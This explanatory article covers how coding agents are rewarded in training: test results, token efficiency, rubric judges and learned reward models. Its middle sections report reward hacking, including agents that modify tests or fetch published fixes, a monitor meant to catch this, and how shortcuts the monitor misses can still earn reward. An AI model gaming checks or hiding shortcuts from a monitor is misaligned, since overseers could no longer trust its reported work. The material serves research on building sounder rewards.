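# Rewarding coding agents for token efficiency and code quality as well as correctness

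## How coding agents are trained by reward, and what tests leave out

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a codebase. A programmer gives it a request, such as a bug report, and the agent works on it over many turns before stopping. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from automated tests, and is 1 if the final code passes them and 0 if it does not.

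Programmers mostly want working code from an agent, but that is rarely all they want. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the model behind a commercial code editor, notes that programmers also value readability, short waiting times and low cost, while the usual evaluations mostly measure whether the code works. Some developers therefore also reward agents for writing better code and for processing less text to produce it. Disagreements start over how much weight to give these additional rewards, which no automatic check can settle.

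### One rollout and its cost

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final state of the code. It begins with a codebase in an isolated container and a prompt that describes the task. The agent then takes a series of actions, each consisting of one or more tool calls. Each call returns text, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test run, and the agent uses everything returned so far to choose its next action. The tools are few and general. Cursor's model, for example, can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web.

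Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge by the token. Output tokens cost the most because the model has to generate them one at a time (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*).

Most of the bill for running a coding agent comes from text that is sent to the model repeatedly, not from the code the agent writes. Every call sends the whole conversation so far, including each file the agent has opened and each error log it has produced. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, seven calls process 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 14,000 tokens, or 56,000 in all, and 44 calls process 1.98 million. The longer rollout makes about six times as many calls but uses about 35 times as many tokens.

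Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means they store the work of processing earlier text and charge much less for reading it again. The number of tokens is still very large. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPlan*, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of real repository issues and measured an average of 3.7 million tokens per issue, 98% of them cache reads. For a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest part of the dollar cost in every phase of the work, even at the discounted price. The calls also take time, because they run one after another and many of them wait for a test suite to finish.

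Two rollouts can reach the same result with very different numbers of calls and tokens. In one case from Sepidband and colleagues, the ordinary agent fixed an issue in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens. A modified agent, which had an extra tool that provided a graph of how execution moves through the faulty function, fixed it in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. Both found the right file by their second call, but the ordinary agent then spent 27 more calls reading related tests before its first edit and another 21 checking its work afterward. Because only one agent had the graph, this comparison does not show how much an unchanged agent varies between rollouts.

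Bai and colleagues measured how much token use varies between runs of the same task. They ran eight models four times each on 500 tasks. On average, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases the gap reached a factor of 30. Accuracy rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, while repeated viewing and editing of the same files rose steeply in the runs that used the most tokens.

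Token efficiency means how few tokens the agent uses to finish a task. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, count them by adding up the input and output tokens of every turn. The literature also uses "efficiency" for how fast the finished program runs, which is a separate measure. An agent can use three million tokens to write a function that runs in a millisecond. When Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, list efficiency among the goals of software, alongside correctness, security and readability, they mostly mean the efficiency of the program.

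### From a reward to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is comparatively simple for chat models because each prompt gets one response and one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision problem with a single step. An agent makes many decisions in a row, sees only part of its environment at any moment, and may not learn whether any of its decisions worked until the end.

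Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training coding agents by reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems.

1. The current model attempts the same task several times. It picks its tokens with some randomness, so the rollouts in this group differ.
2. A verifier scores each rollout. "Verifier" here covers whatever produces the reward: a test suite, another model or a person.
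3. The training program works out each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward stands above or below the average of the group.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each step keeps the model from lurching.

For a group of K rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_K, the advantage of rollout i is

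**Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)**

If two of four rollouts pass the tests and two fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts, K, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

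If only one rollout had passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The lone success would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success pulls harder than a common one. If all four pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that task, however much the four attempts differed. (Some developers, Cursor among them, leave out the division by the standard deviation, a choice that matters once the reward has more than one term.)

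In the basic form of the method, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If an agent reads 27 irrelevant files and then fixes the bug, training reinforces the reading as much as the fix. Over many groups, this reinforcement of useless steps should partly cancel, because they appear in failed rollouts too, but the training signal from a single rollout doesn't distinguish them from useful steps.

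### Two solutions, one reward

Most success figures quoted for coding agents come from *SWE-bench* (2023) and its descendants. The original benchmark has 2,294 problems drawn from real GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its edited version of the project passes the tests attached to the issue, and its resolve rate is the share of problems it solves.

Researchers in this area most often use SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the benchmark. OpenAI made it with the benchmark's creators because some of the original problems had vague descriptions or overly specific tests, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). Cursor points out that OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. The difference in score between two ways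 of training the same model is therefore more reliable than either score on its own.

Now put token counts next to the four rollouts of the worked example. The counts are invented, but their range is realistic.

| Rollout | Tokens used | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | pass | 1 | +1 |
| B | 2,000,000 | pass | 1 | +1 |
| C | 400,000 | fail | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3,000,000 | fail | 0 | −1 |

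Rollout B used forty times as many tokens as rollout A, but training pushes the model towards both equally. If A and B had been the only rollouts in the group, both advantages would have been zero.

Training a coding agent only on test results can make it use many more tokens. Li and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 with GRPO on 640 tasks, using only the test result as reward, and then evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified. The smallest model's resolve rate rose from 32.8% to 37.4%, while its average token use rose from 4.5 to 6.8 million per task. The largest model's resolve rate rose from 57.2% to 59.2%, while its token use rose nearly 80%, from 2.9 to 5.2 million per task. A plausible explanation is that looking at the files again or running another test sometimes saves an attempt that would have failed, and the reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens, so the model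 learns to do this more often. This is one training set-up, though, and training on tests alone may not always lengthen rollouts this much.

The test reward doesn't measure output quality either, meaning what a reviewer cares about beyond working code: whether the change stays within the scope of the request, is readable, fits the rest of the codebase, and comes with useful tests. If rollout A changed four lines, and rollout B pasted the same block of code into six files and left its debugging scripts behind, both would still get 1 as long as the tests passed. Failed attempts all get 0, although Wu and colleagues observe that some find the relevant code and make progress towards a fix while others achieve little.

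### What a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed automatic check, such as whether the tests pass. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the existing recipe for training on human preferences and replaced its learned reward model with a verification function. A non-verifiable reward depends on a judgement that no automatic check can settle. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives aesthetics and creativity as examples, and says that these rewards have to come from people, from models trained on people's preferences, or from a language model's annotations.

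Developers have good reasons to prefer verifiable rewards where they can get them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, says that a checking program is nearly free to run, returns the same score every time and can't be swayed by flattery. It also says such rewards are hard to cheat, provided that what the program checks is the same as the goal. Passing a test suite is often close to doing what a maintainer wanted, but it is not the same.

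*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a better program could eventually check everything tests leave out. Where people disagree about which outputs are acceptable, no deterministic checker can be right every time, because the task and the answer together do not determine whether the answer is acceptable. Having several acceptable answers is not itself a problem, since a checker can accept them all. But for the same request and patch, one maintainer may merge the patch while another asks for a rewrite. A checker that receives only the request and the patch must return one verdict, so it is wrong for one of them.

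Tests miss both token use and code quality, but in different ways, and the rest of the subject depends on that difference.

The provider's log gives the exact number of tokens an agent used, but it is harder to determine how many the task needed. The successful rollout with the fewest tokens in a group gives an upper limit at best, because another attempt might use fewer, and the rollout may have succeeded by skipping a check that the next task will require. Human estimates aren't a reliable guide either. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' ratings of how long a professional would need for each SWE-bench Verified task and found only a modest association (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

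A program also can't check what a saved token is worth. A programmer waiting at the screen may accept slightly less reliability for a quick answer, while one who leaves the agent running overnight may not. Using fewer tokens doesn't always save money, either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. Anyone who adds a length penalty, a reward term that falls as the rollout uses more tokens, turns, or tool calls, has to choose how much saving them is worth.

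Code quality is harder to reward than token efficiency because it has no undisputed measure. A program can count changed lines or measure how deeply the loops nest, but whether forty changed lines are too many depends on the request and the project. A person or a model has to judge the code to give it a score, and someone still has to decide how much weight that score should have relative to passing the tests.

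### When the score and the goal come apart

All these rewards are proxies for what the user wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that builds the Qwen models, starts from the premise that this is true of every verifier. Some of the resulting errors are accidental. A test suite that checks too little may pass a wrong solution, which training then reinforces, and one that is too strict may fail a correct solution, which training then penalises.

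Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping forms. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent exploits it while staying within the rules. In the second, the scoring rule is reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the agent get around the task. Qwen's examples with test-based rewards include an agent that retrieves the original fix from the internet and one that modifies the tests.

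*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy reward, the one used in training, with the true reward. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible ways of behaving, a proxy that differs in substance from the true reward meets this condition only if one of the two is constant, meaning it is the same whatever the agent does. This result rules out a general guarantee that optimizing an approximate reward is safe, though it doesn't show that a given agent will find the exploit.

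Rollout B solved the task but used two million tokens. This isn't reward hacking, because the extra tokens earned it no extra reward; the reward had no term for token use. Adding one fixes that omission, but new reward terms may make hacking possible. An agent penalized for tokens could save them by skipping its tests or giving up early, and an agent scored by a judge could learn to write what the judge scores highly, even if the code is no better.

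Developers and researchers hold four main views on where the reward should come from. One relies on tests. Another adds a judge model, a language model that scores the agent's work, usually against a list of criteria called a rubric. A third bases the reward on how users react to the agent's work, and a fourth penalizes the agent for the tokens it uses. These views disagree on four questions: whether code that passes its tests meets a maintainer's standard, how to combine success, token use and quality into one score, whether pressure to use fewer tokens lowers accuracy, and whether judge scores and penalties still reflect what they were meant to measure once a model is trained to optimize them.

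## The case for letting tests decide

Developers who want tests alone to set the reward know that tests are often wrong, but they argue that a test's errors are easier to find and fix than a judge model's. A test is a program, so when it passes a bad patch, someone can close the gap, and the correction applies to every later rollout. A judge model may overrate one patch for its tidy comments and another for its confident summary, and it may score the same patch differently on another run. Tests also take little compute, give repeatable results and aren't affected by how a patch is presented. When a reward is wrong, these developers would repair the tests or drop the task. They think adding a judge model's score to the reward would introduce a new source of error, which the agent could learn to exploit.

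Rewarding a coding agent only for passing tests can improve it a lot. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks using only reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the final code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

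The developers also noticed habits they had never directly rewarded. The agent began to think through edge cases, and to find and run the project's existing tests before submitting. It used about 2,000 thinking tokens on a step where it was locating a bug, and only 100 to 200 on routine steps such as searching for a term. If that is typical, a good test-based reward produces some of the care and token efficiency that other developers try to get by adding reward terms. But the evidence is a handful of examples, and the agent took more steps per rollout as training went on, so it isn't clear that its rollouts came to use fewer tokens overall.

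### Turning a pull request into a task

Training at this scale needs thousands of tasks with tests, far more than anyone would write by hand. Developers take them from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests. A pull request that fixes a reported issue often provides everything a task needs: the issue describes the problem, the changed source code is a reference solution, and the new or changed tests can check other solutions. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind the Qwen models' tasks.

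1. A language model splits the pull request into the fix and the tests. The pipeline discards pull requests that have no tests.
2. A building agent sets up the project in a container as it stood before the fix, adds the tests, and writes a script that runs them and returns pass or fail. If the original tests are hard to run on their own, the agent may write new ones.
3. The pipeline runs the script on the code without the fix, where it must fail, and on the code with the fix, where it must pass. If either result is wrong, the building agent tries again.
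4. In training, the coding agent gets the issue and the old code. The script's verdict on its final code is the reward.

Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it depend on something the fix changed, and the pass shows that at least one solution exists. On a held-out set of pull requests, letting the building agent retry raised the build success rate from 82.6% to 94%. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same before-and-after check and also rejects tasks where the reference fix breaks previously passing tests.

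A script can meet both conditions without running the project, by searching the source files for a line that the fix adds. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model read each script and reject those that only match text. They compared several models as building agents on 320 pull requests. With Claude Opus 4.5, 85.0% of the scripts distinguished the two versions of the code, but only 77.8% did so by running it. The agent that builds the tests can therefore introduce reward hacking before the coding agent attempts anything.

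The pipeline started from about 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports a much stricter selection, from 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks, with a median fix of 34 lines across three files. Most of the other pull requests were excluded because they lacked tests or a linked issue.

Choosing tasks this way leaves the training set with very little work done only to improve code quality, even though programmers do a lot of it. A pull request that only makes code easier to read doesn't change its behaviour, so a test of behaviour gives the same result before and after. Such a pull request fails the before-and-after check unless its tests happen to depend on something like a renamed function.

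### What wrong verdicts teach

A false positive is a wrong solution that passes the tests, and a false negative is a correct solution that fails them. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains one of each:

| Rollout | Fix | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | correct | pass | 1 | +1 |
| F | wrong | pass (false positive) | 1 | +1 |
| G | correct | fail (false negative) | 0 | −1 |
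| H | wrong | fail | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the wrong fix in F as strongly as the correct one in E, and discourages the correct fix in G as strongly as the wrong one in H. On average, the model learns nothing about correctness from this group. A lone success has a larger effect on training than a common one, so a false positive on a difficult task is especially harmful.

Scattered errors of this sort mostly add noise, but an agent can pick up a habit from errors that follow a pattern. If the tests in many tasks never include an empty input, the agent can learn that empty inputs don't matter.

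Qwen gives examples of both kinds of error in tasks taken from real pull requests. One issue consisted only of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for operators that the issue didn't mention. Another task's tests required an output message containing a spelling mistake, so an agent that spelled the message correctly would fail. In a third, the issue described an import that failed when an optional package was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations. All of these tests can distinguish the old code from the reference fix, but they don't reliably show whether an agent's fix is correct.

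Even a sound test can reward the wrong behaviour. Together AI found that an agent would sometimes stumble on a correct patch early in a rollout, fail to realize it, and keep editing other files until it ran out of time or steps. If the tests still passed, training reinforced the aimless editing along with the fix, and over many updates this could make training collapse. To prevent this, the developers excluded any rollout that hit a limit from the update, so the agent earned a reward only for work it had deliberately submitted. This changed when a test result counted and did not require a judge.

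### Filtering out bad tasks

Engineers can remove faulty tasks by hand, and *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) lists this as the last step in building SWE-bench Verified. Doing the same for 800,000 tasks would take an enormous amount of skilled labour.

Qwen used a judge model for this. The judge works inside the task's container, where it can read files, run commands and inspect the tests. It checks whether the issue is clear enough for someone to attempt a fix and whether the tests match the issue's requirements. It can also flag tests as too strict or too lenient. Several copies of the judge vote on each task.

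The team checked the judge against tasks that people had labelled. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that it finds. The version that saw worked examples and the reference fix had these results:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the issue clear? | 100% | 83.12% |
| Do the tests match the issue? | 75.93% | 87.23% |

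If "positive" means that a task is sound, as the label names suggest, every issue the judge called clear was clear, but about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it approved had mismatched tests. Judging whether the tests match is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code which behaviour they exercise. Without the reference fix, its precision and recall on this question were both 78.72%. Seeing the fix helped it recognize more of the matching tests, but also led it to approve slightly more that didn't match.

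Qwen then trained a model on the filtered tasks. It scored higher than a model trained on the unfiltered tasks on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are simply hard may therefore use a lot of computing time on tasks that no honest attempt can pass.

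Other evidence suggests that better tests don't always produce a better agent. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of individual test assertions in SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks, which kept 1,087 tasks. The researchers then wrote extra tests that caught a quarter of the remaining false positives. Training against these stricter tests lowered the average training reward by 13 points. When the researchers used the same tests to re-grade patches from a run that had trained without them, that run's reward fell by about as much. Training on the stricter tests had apparently not made the model better at passing them, and its success on held-out tasks did not detectably change.

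This is a problem for anyone who expects each repair to improve performance. The repair may have been too small to matter, since it caught only a quarter of the false positives and the rest still earned full reward. The researchers nonetheless conclude that a good task has tests that "reward exactly the correct fixes", and they warn that neither the pass rate nor the training reward shows whether a task meets that standard.

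### Penalizing illegitimate routes to a pass

Even a faithful test can reward an agent that copied a published fix instead of diagnosing the bug, because the test checks only the final code. Qwen first blocked the shortcuts it knew about by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

In a review of rollouts after these repairs, most kinds of suspicious behaviour, including attempts to alter the tests, were associated with success rates below the 60.0% average. The clearest exception was retrieving a ready-made solution, which happened in only 4.3% of rollouts, but 72.3% of those passed. These are correlations, and an agent may be more likely to tamper with the tests when already stuck. Still, they fit the view that repairing the environment can stop many shortcuts from helping agents pass.

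To catch the remaining shortcuts, the team added a behaviour monitor to training. The monitor checks the record of each rollout, including its commands, network requests and edits, for patterns that suggest the agent tried to obtain the answer instead of solving the problem. When it finds one, the training program penalises the tokens involved. At intervals, a reviewing agent checks a sample of recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list of patterns.

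Qwen compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. A rollout that passes the tests is a hacked pass if it triggers the monitor and a clean pass if it doesn't. The ordinary resolve rate counts both.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
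| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The average clean rate rose by 20 points while the ordinary resolve rate fell by almost eight. A developer who looked only at the resolve rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified were hacked.

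### How far to trust the clean rate

The clean rate depends on the same kind of monitor that shaped the training. If the agent finds a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize, training rewards it and the evaluation counts it as clean. The penalty also makes such shortcuts relatively more attractive, because recognized ones no longer earn reward. The hacked rate of 0.56% therefore includes only hacking that the monitor could detect, and the real rate may be higher. The periodic reviews reduce this problem, since the reviewing agent also reads passing rollouts that the monitor didn't flag. But the reviewer is another model and may miss the same shortcuts. A stronger check would be to have people read a random sample of clean passes, or to rerun the evaluation in an environment where the agent can't access the published fixes.

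The 20-point gain also reflects more than improved skill. The evaluation counts every hacked pass as a failure, even on tasks the agent could have solved honestly, so some of the gain probably comes from the agent now honestly solving tasks it could already solve. Qwen's training curves also show that the unmonitored model's clean rate dropped sharply late in training, so part of the final gap reflects that model getting worse. Both effects are good reasons to use a monitor, but they don't mean that the monitor taught the agent to fix a fifth more bugs.

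Critics can also point out that the repaired system already relies heavily on the judgement of language models. They separate the fix from the tests, check that the test script runs the code, decide whether the tests match the issue, and look for new ways of cheating. A developer who accepts these uses can hardly object to judge models on principle.

Defenders of tests reply that these models check the tests rather than replace them. The code still has to run and pass, and a model's approval can't raise a patch's reward. The models' mistakes also do less harm than a judge's. If the task filter wrongly rejects a good task, the developer loses one task out of hundreds of thousands, but if a judge overrates a patch, training directly reinforces whatever the judge overrated.

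This reply works well for the task filter, which runs before training starts, so the coding agent can't learn to exploit it. It works less well for the behaviour monitor, which changes the reward of individual rollouts during training. The monitor can only take reward away, so the agent can't use it to turn a failure into a pass. But the agent can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't detect, and Qwen itself argues that verifiers have to keep changing as agents improve.

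### A cheaper rule in place of tests

Running a project's tests requires a working copy of the project, and early in 2025 far fewer of these were available for training. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by never running the code. Its reward compared the text of the model's patch with that of the patch the project had accepted. The reward was −1 if the output was in the wrong format, and otherwise a similarity score from 0 to 1. The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, so a reward computed without running any code could still teach a model to fix bugs. A variant that gave no partial credit, rewarding only an exact match with the accepted patch, worked less well.

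This rule has most of the advantages that people claim for tests. Its weakness is that two patches can look alike but behave differently. If the accepted patch changes "<" to "<=", a patch that changes it to ">=" is almost identical in text but wrong. A patch that fixes the same bug by rewriting the loop may be correct but score poorly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that are equivalent to the accepted one but written differently.

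SWE-RL therefore helps show what makes tests valuable. The reward has to follow a fixed rule, and that rule has to depend on what the code does when it runs. Pipelines such as the one Chen and colleagues describe can now build hundreds of thousands of runnable projects, so there is less reason to use a substitute for running tests.

### Execution as the anchor

Masud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of more than 50 papers on reward design for software tasks. For resolving issues, they advise making test execution the primary reward whenever the project's tests are available. If running the tests on every rollout is impractical, developers can use signals that are easier to compute to choose which candidates to test. Similarity scores and learned preferences can help when so few attempts pass that the agent gets little feedback, but developers shouldn't treat either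 as evidence that the code is correct. They also warn against weighted sums in which a high score on one of these signals can make up for a failed test.

The advice summarizes existing practice and comes with no new experiments. It is strongest on correctness, where no other signal can match running the code. It is less helpful for choosing between two patches that both pass. Qwen makes the same point about its own system, noting that one bug fix may repair the underlying cause while another only suppresses the symptom, yet a pass-or-fail reward scores them equally. More tests can sometimes expose the second kind of fix, because the underlying bug will surface with some other input. But tests can't show which of two equally correct patches is easier to read, and passing them doesn't establish that maintainers would accept a patch. For such secondary goals, Masud and colleagues allow rewards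 based on human or model preferences, preferably only after the code has passed its tests.

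## The case for judging quality with rubrics and models

Developers who want judge models in the reward argue that tests can't fully capture some requests. A web page's code can run without errors and still produce a clumsy layout and broken animations. A request to build a whole application leaves most of the design open, so a test suite written in advance can't cover every reasonable version. Even for an ordinary bug fix, two patches can pass the same tests even though a reviewer would merge one and send the other back.

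Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced a new coding model in October 2025. In the announcement, *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues argue that rewarding a model only for passing tests gives it no incentive to write good code, which leads to verbose code with excessive error handling. They report no experiment that isolates this cause.

Graded scores also let the model learn from groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, as long as the differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

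### Rubrics written for one repository

A generic rubric might ask whether a patch is "clean" or "correct", which leaves almost everything to the judge. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the data company Scale AI, in which a model explores the project and then writes a separate rubric for each task.

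1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It has 30 turns to search the files, read the relevant code and trace what calls it. It can't see the reference fix or the hidden tests.
2. The agent writes a list of criteria, more than 20 on average, each with a weight of 3 (must have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). They cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating and needless refactoring, and whether the code should run as intended.
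3. A judge model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the rubric and a finished patch. It marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not, without running any code.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight.

With weight wᵢ and mark sᵢ for criterion i, the score is

**S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ**

A model writes criteria that are easier to check if it explores the project first. For a bug in how a parser handled comparison operators, the model working from the issue alone wrote that the patch should target the relevant code paths. After reading the code, it wrote that the patch should add a `visit_Compare` method to a named class. A judge can confirm the second criterion quickly, but a correct fix in another place would fail it.

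Here is an invented rubric for such a bug, applied to three of the rollouts from the earlier worked example. Rollout A is the four-line fix, and rollout B is the one with pasted code and leftover debugging scripts. Rollout C failed the tests because it broke another operator.

| Criterion | Weight | A (passes) | B (passes) | C (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the comparison operators in the issue | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
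| Leaves other operators working as before | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edits only the parser file | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves no debugging scripts or copied code | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds a test for the new behaviour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **11** | **10/11 = 0.91** | **6/11 = 0.55** | **8/11 = 0.73** |

The rubric separates A from B, which the tests could not do. But it also puts C above B, although C breaks working code and B doesn't. If the two must-have criteria each weighed 6 instead of 3, B would score 12/17, or 0.71, and C 11/17, or 0.65. Whether training favours B or C therefore depends on a weight that the rubric's writer picked.

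Raghavendra and colleagues tested their scores by using them to choose among finished patches. Two open models attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times, and each method picked one patch per task. A pick counted as correct if it passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
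| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge asked directly whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written after exploring the project | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed roughly 60% of the gap between random and perfect choice. When the rubrics were written from the issue alone, without exploring the project, the result for the weaker model fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below what the judge achieved with no rubric. The result for the stronger model fell by only 1.4 points.

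The model that wrote the rubric mattered more than the model that judged the patches. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, rubrics from the best models led to a resolve rate of about 54%, while those from Qwen3-32B led to about 43%, not far above random choice. With a smaller version of GPT-5 as the judge, or with more reasoning by the judge, the resolve rate stayed between 52.6% and 55.0%.

This arrangement would suit training, where many rollouts share a task. The expensive model writes one rubric per task, for about 25 cents on average, and grading each patch then costs about a third of a cent. The grading is also repeatable. When the judge marked 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times each, its verdict changed on only two, though a judge can repeat the same mistake.

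The selection experiment shows that rubrics can predict test results. It is harder to establish whether they also reveal flaws that tests miss. In one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure crashed because a function received no renderer, the object that does the drawing. A patch avoided the crash by returning a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing. It passed every test but scored low on the rubric.

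To see how common such cases are, Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They used GPT-5 to classify the criteria these patches failed. It classed 54% as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the issue. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this isn't an independent check, but it still classed almost half of the failed criteria as being of little use.

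The fixes that human programmers wrote averaged only 0.82 on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 rubrics. They lost points mainly for where and how widely they edited the code. An agent trained on these scores would learn to make the fix that the rubric's writer had in mind, even when the maintainers had accepted a different one. Raghavendra and colleagues leave such training to later work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

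### A model trained to give the score

Instead of using a rubric, a developer can train a reward model, whose output serves as the reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for coding agents.

1. They ran several coding models on four public collections of tasks and gathered more than 400,000 rollouts. After removing unusable ones, and tasks that no rollout had solved, they had about 100,000.
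2. They labelled each rollout by whether its final code passed the task's tests, and trained on two passing rollouts for every failing one.
3. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to read a whole rollout and its patch and answer YES or NO to whether the agent had resolved the issue.
4. To score a new rollout, they divide the probability the model gives to YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. The result lies between 0 and 1.

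The model has to read very long records. With a limit of 32,000 tokens it could score only 12.5% of rollouts, so Shum and colleagues raised the limit to 256,000, which covered all of them. (The rubric judge, by contrast, sees only the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a verifier.)

SWE-RM learned to predict test results, since every label came from a test. It can score patches that have no tests, and a large training set may average out the errors from some faulty tests. But like a test suite, it is meant to judge correctness, and it was not trained to prefer readable code.

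Using SWE-RM to choose the best of 32 finished attempts at each task raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for one coding model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

Shum and colleagues then used the score s as part of the reward in reinforcement learning:

- **1 + s** if the final code passes the tests
- **s** if the agent finishes but the code fails
- **−0.5 + s** if the agent doesn't finish

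A passing rollout earns between 1 and 2, and one that finishes but fails earns between 0 and 1. This prevents a failure from outranking a pass, as rollout C did under the rubric. The learned score ranks the rollouts within each range. An agent trained with this reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone, and gained 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. An agent trained on the learned score alone improved faster at first but ended lower on SWE-bench Verified. On the other benchmarks, it finished about level with the agent trained on tests.

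The improvement probably comes from groups where the tests give every rollout the same reward, since the learned score helps there. This supports the argument for graded rewards, but the improvement is in passing tests, so it is little evidence about code quality.

### A judge that uses the finished page

Web pages are the clearest case of work that tests can't grade, because so much depends on how the page looks and responds. Qwen first built a judge that examines a page's source code and screenshots and gives each checklist item a score from 0 to 10. The checklists average 25.9 items. Over a third of the items concern whether features work, and the rest cover things such as content, appearance and ease of use.

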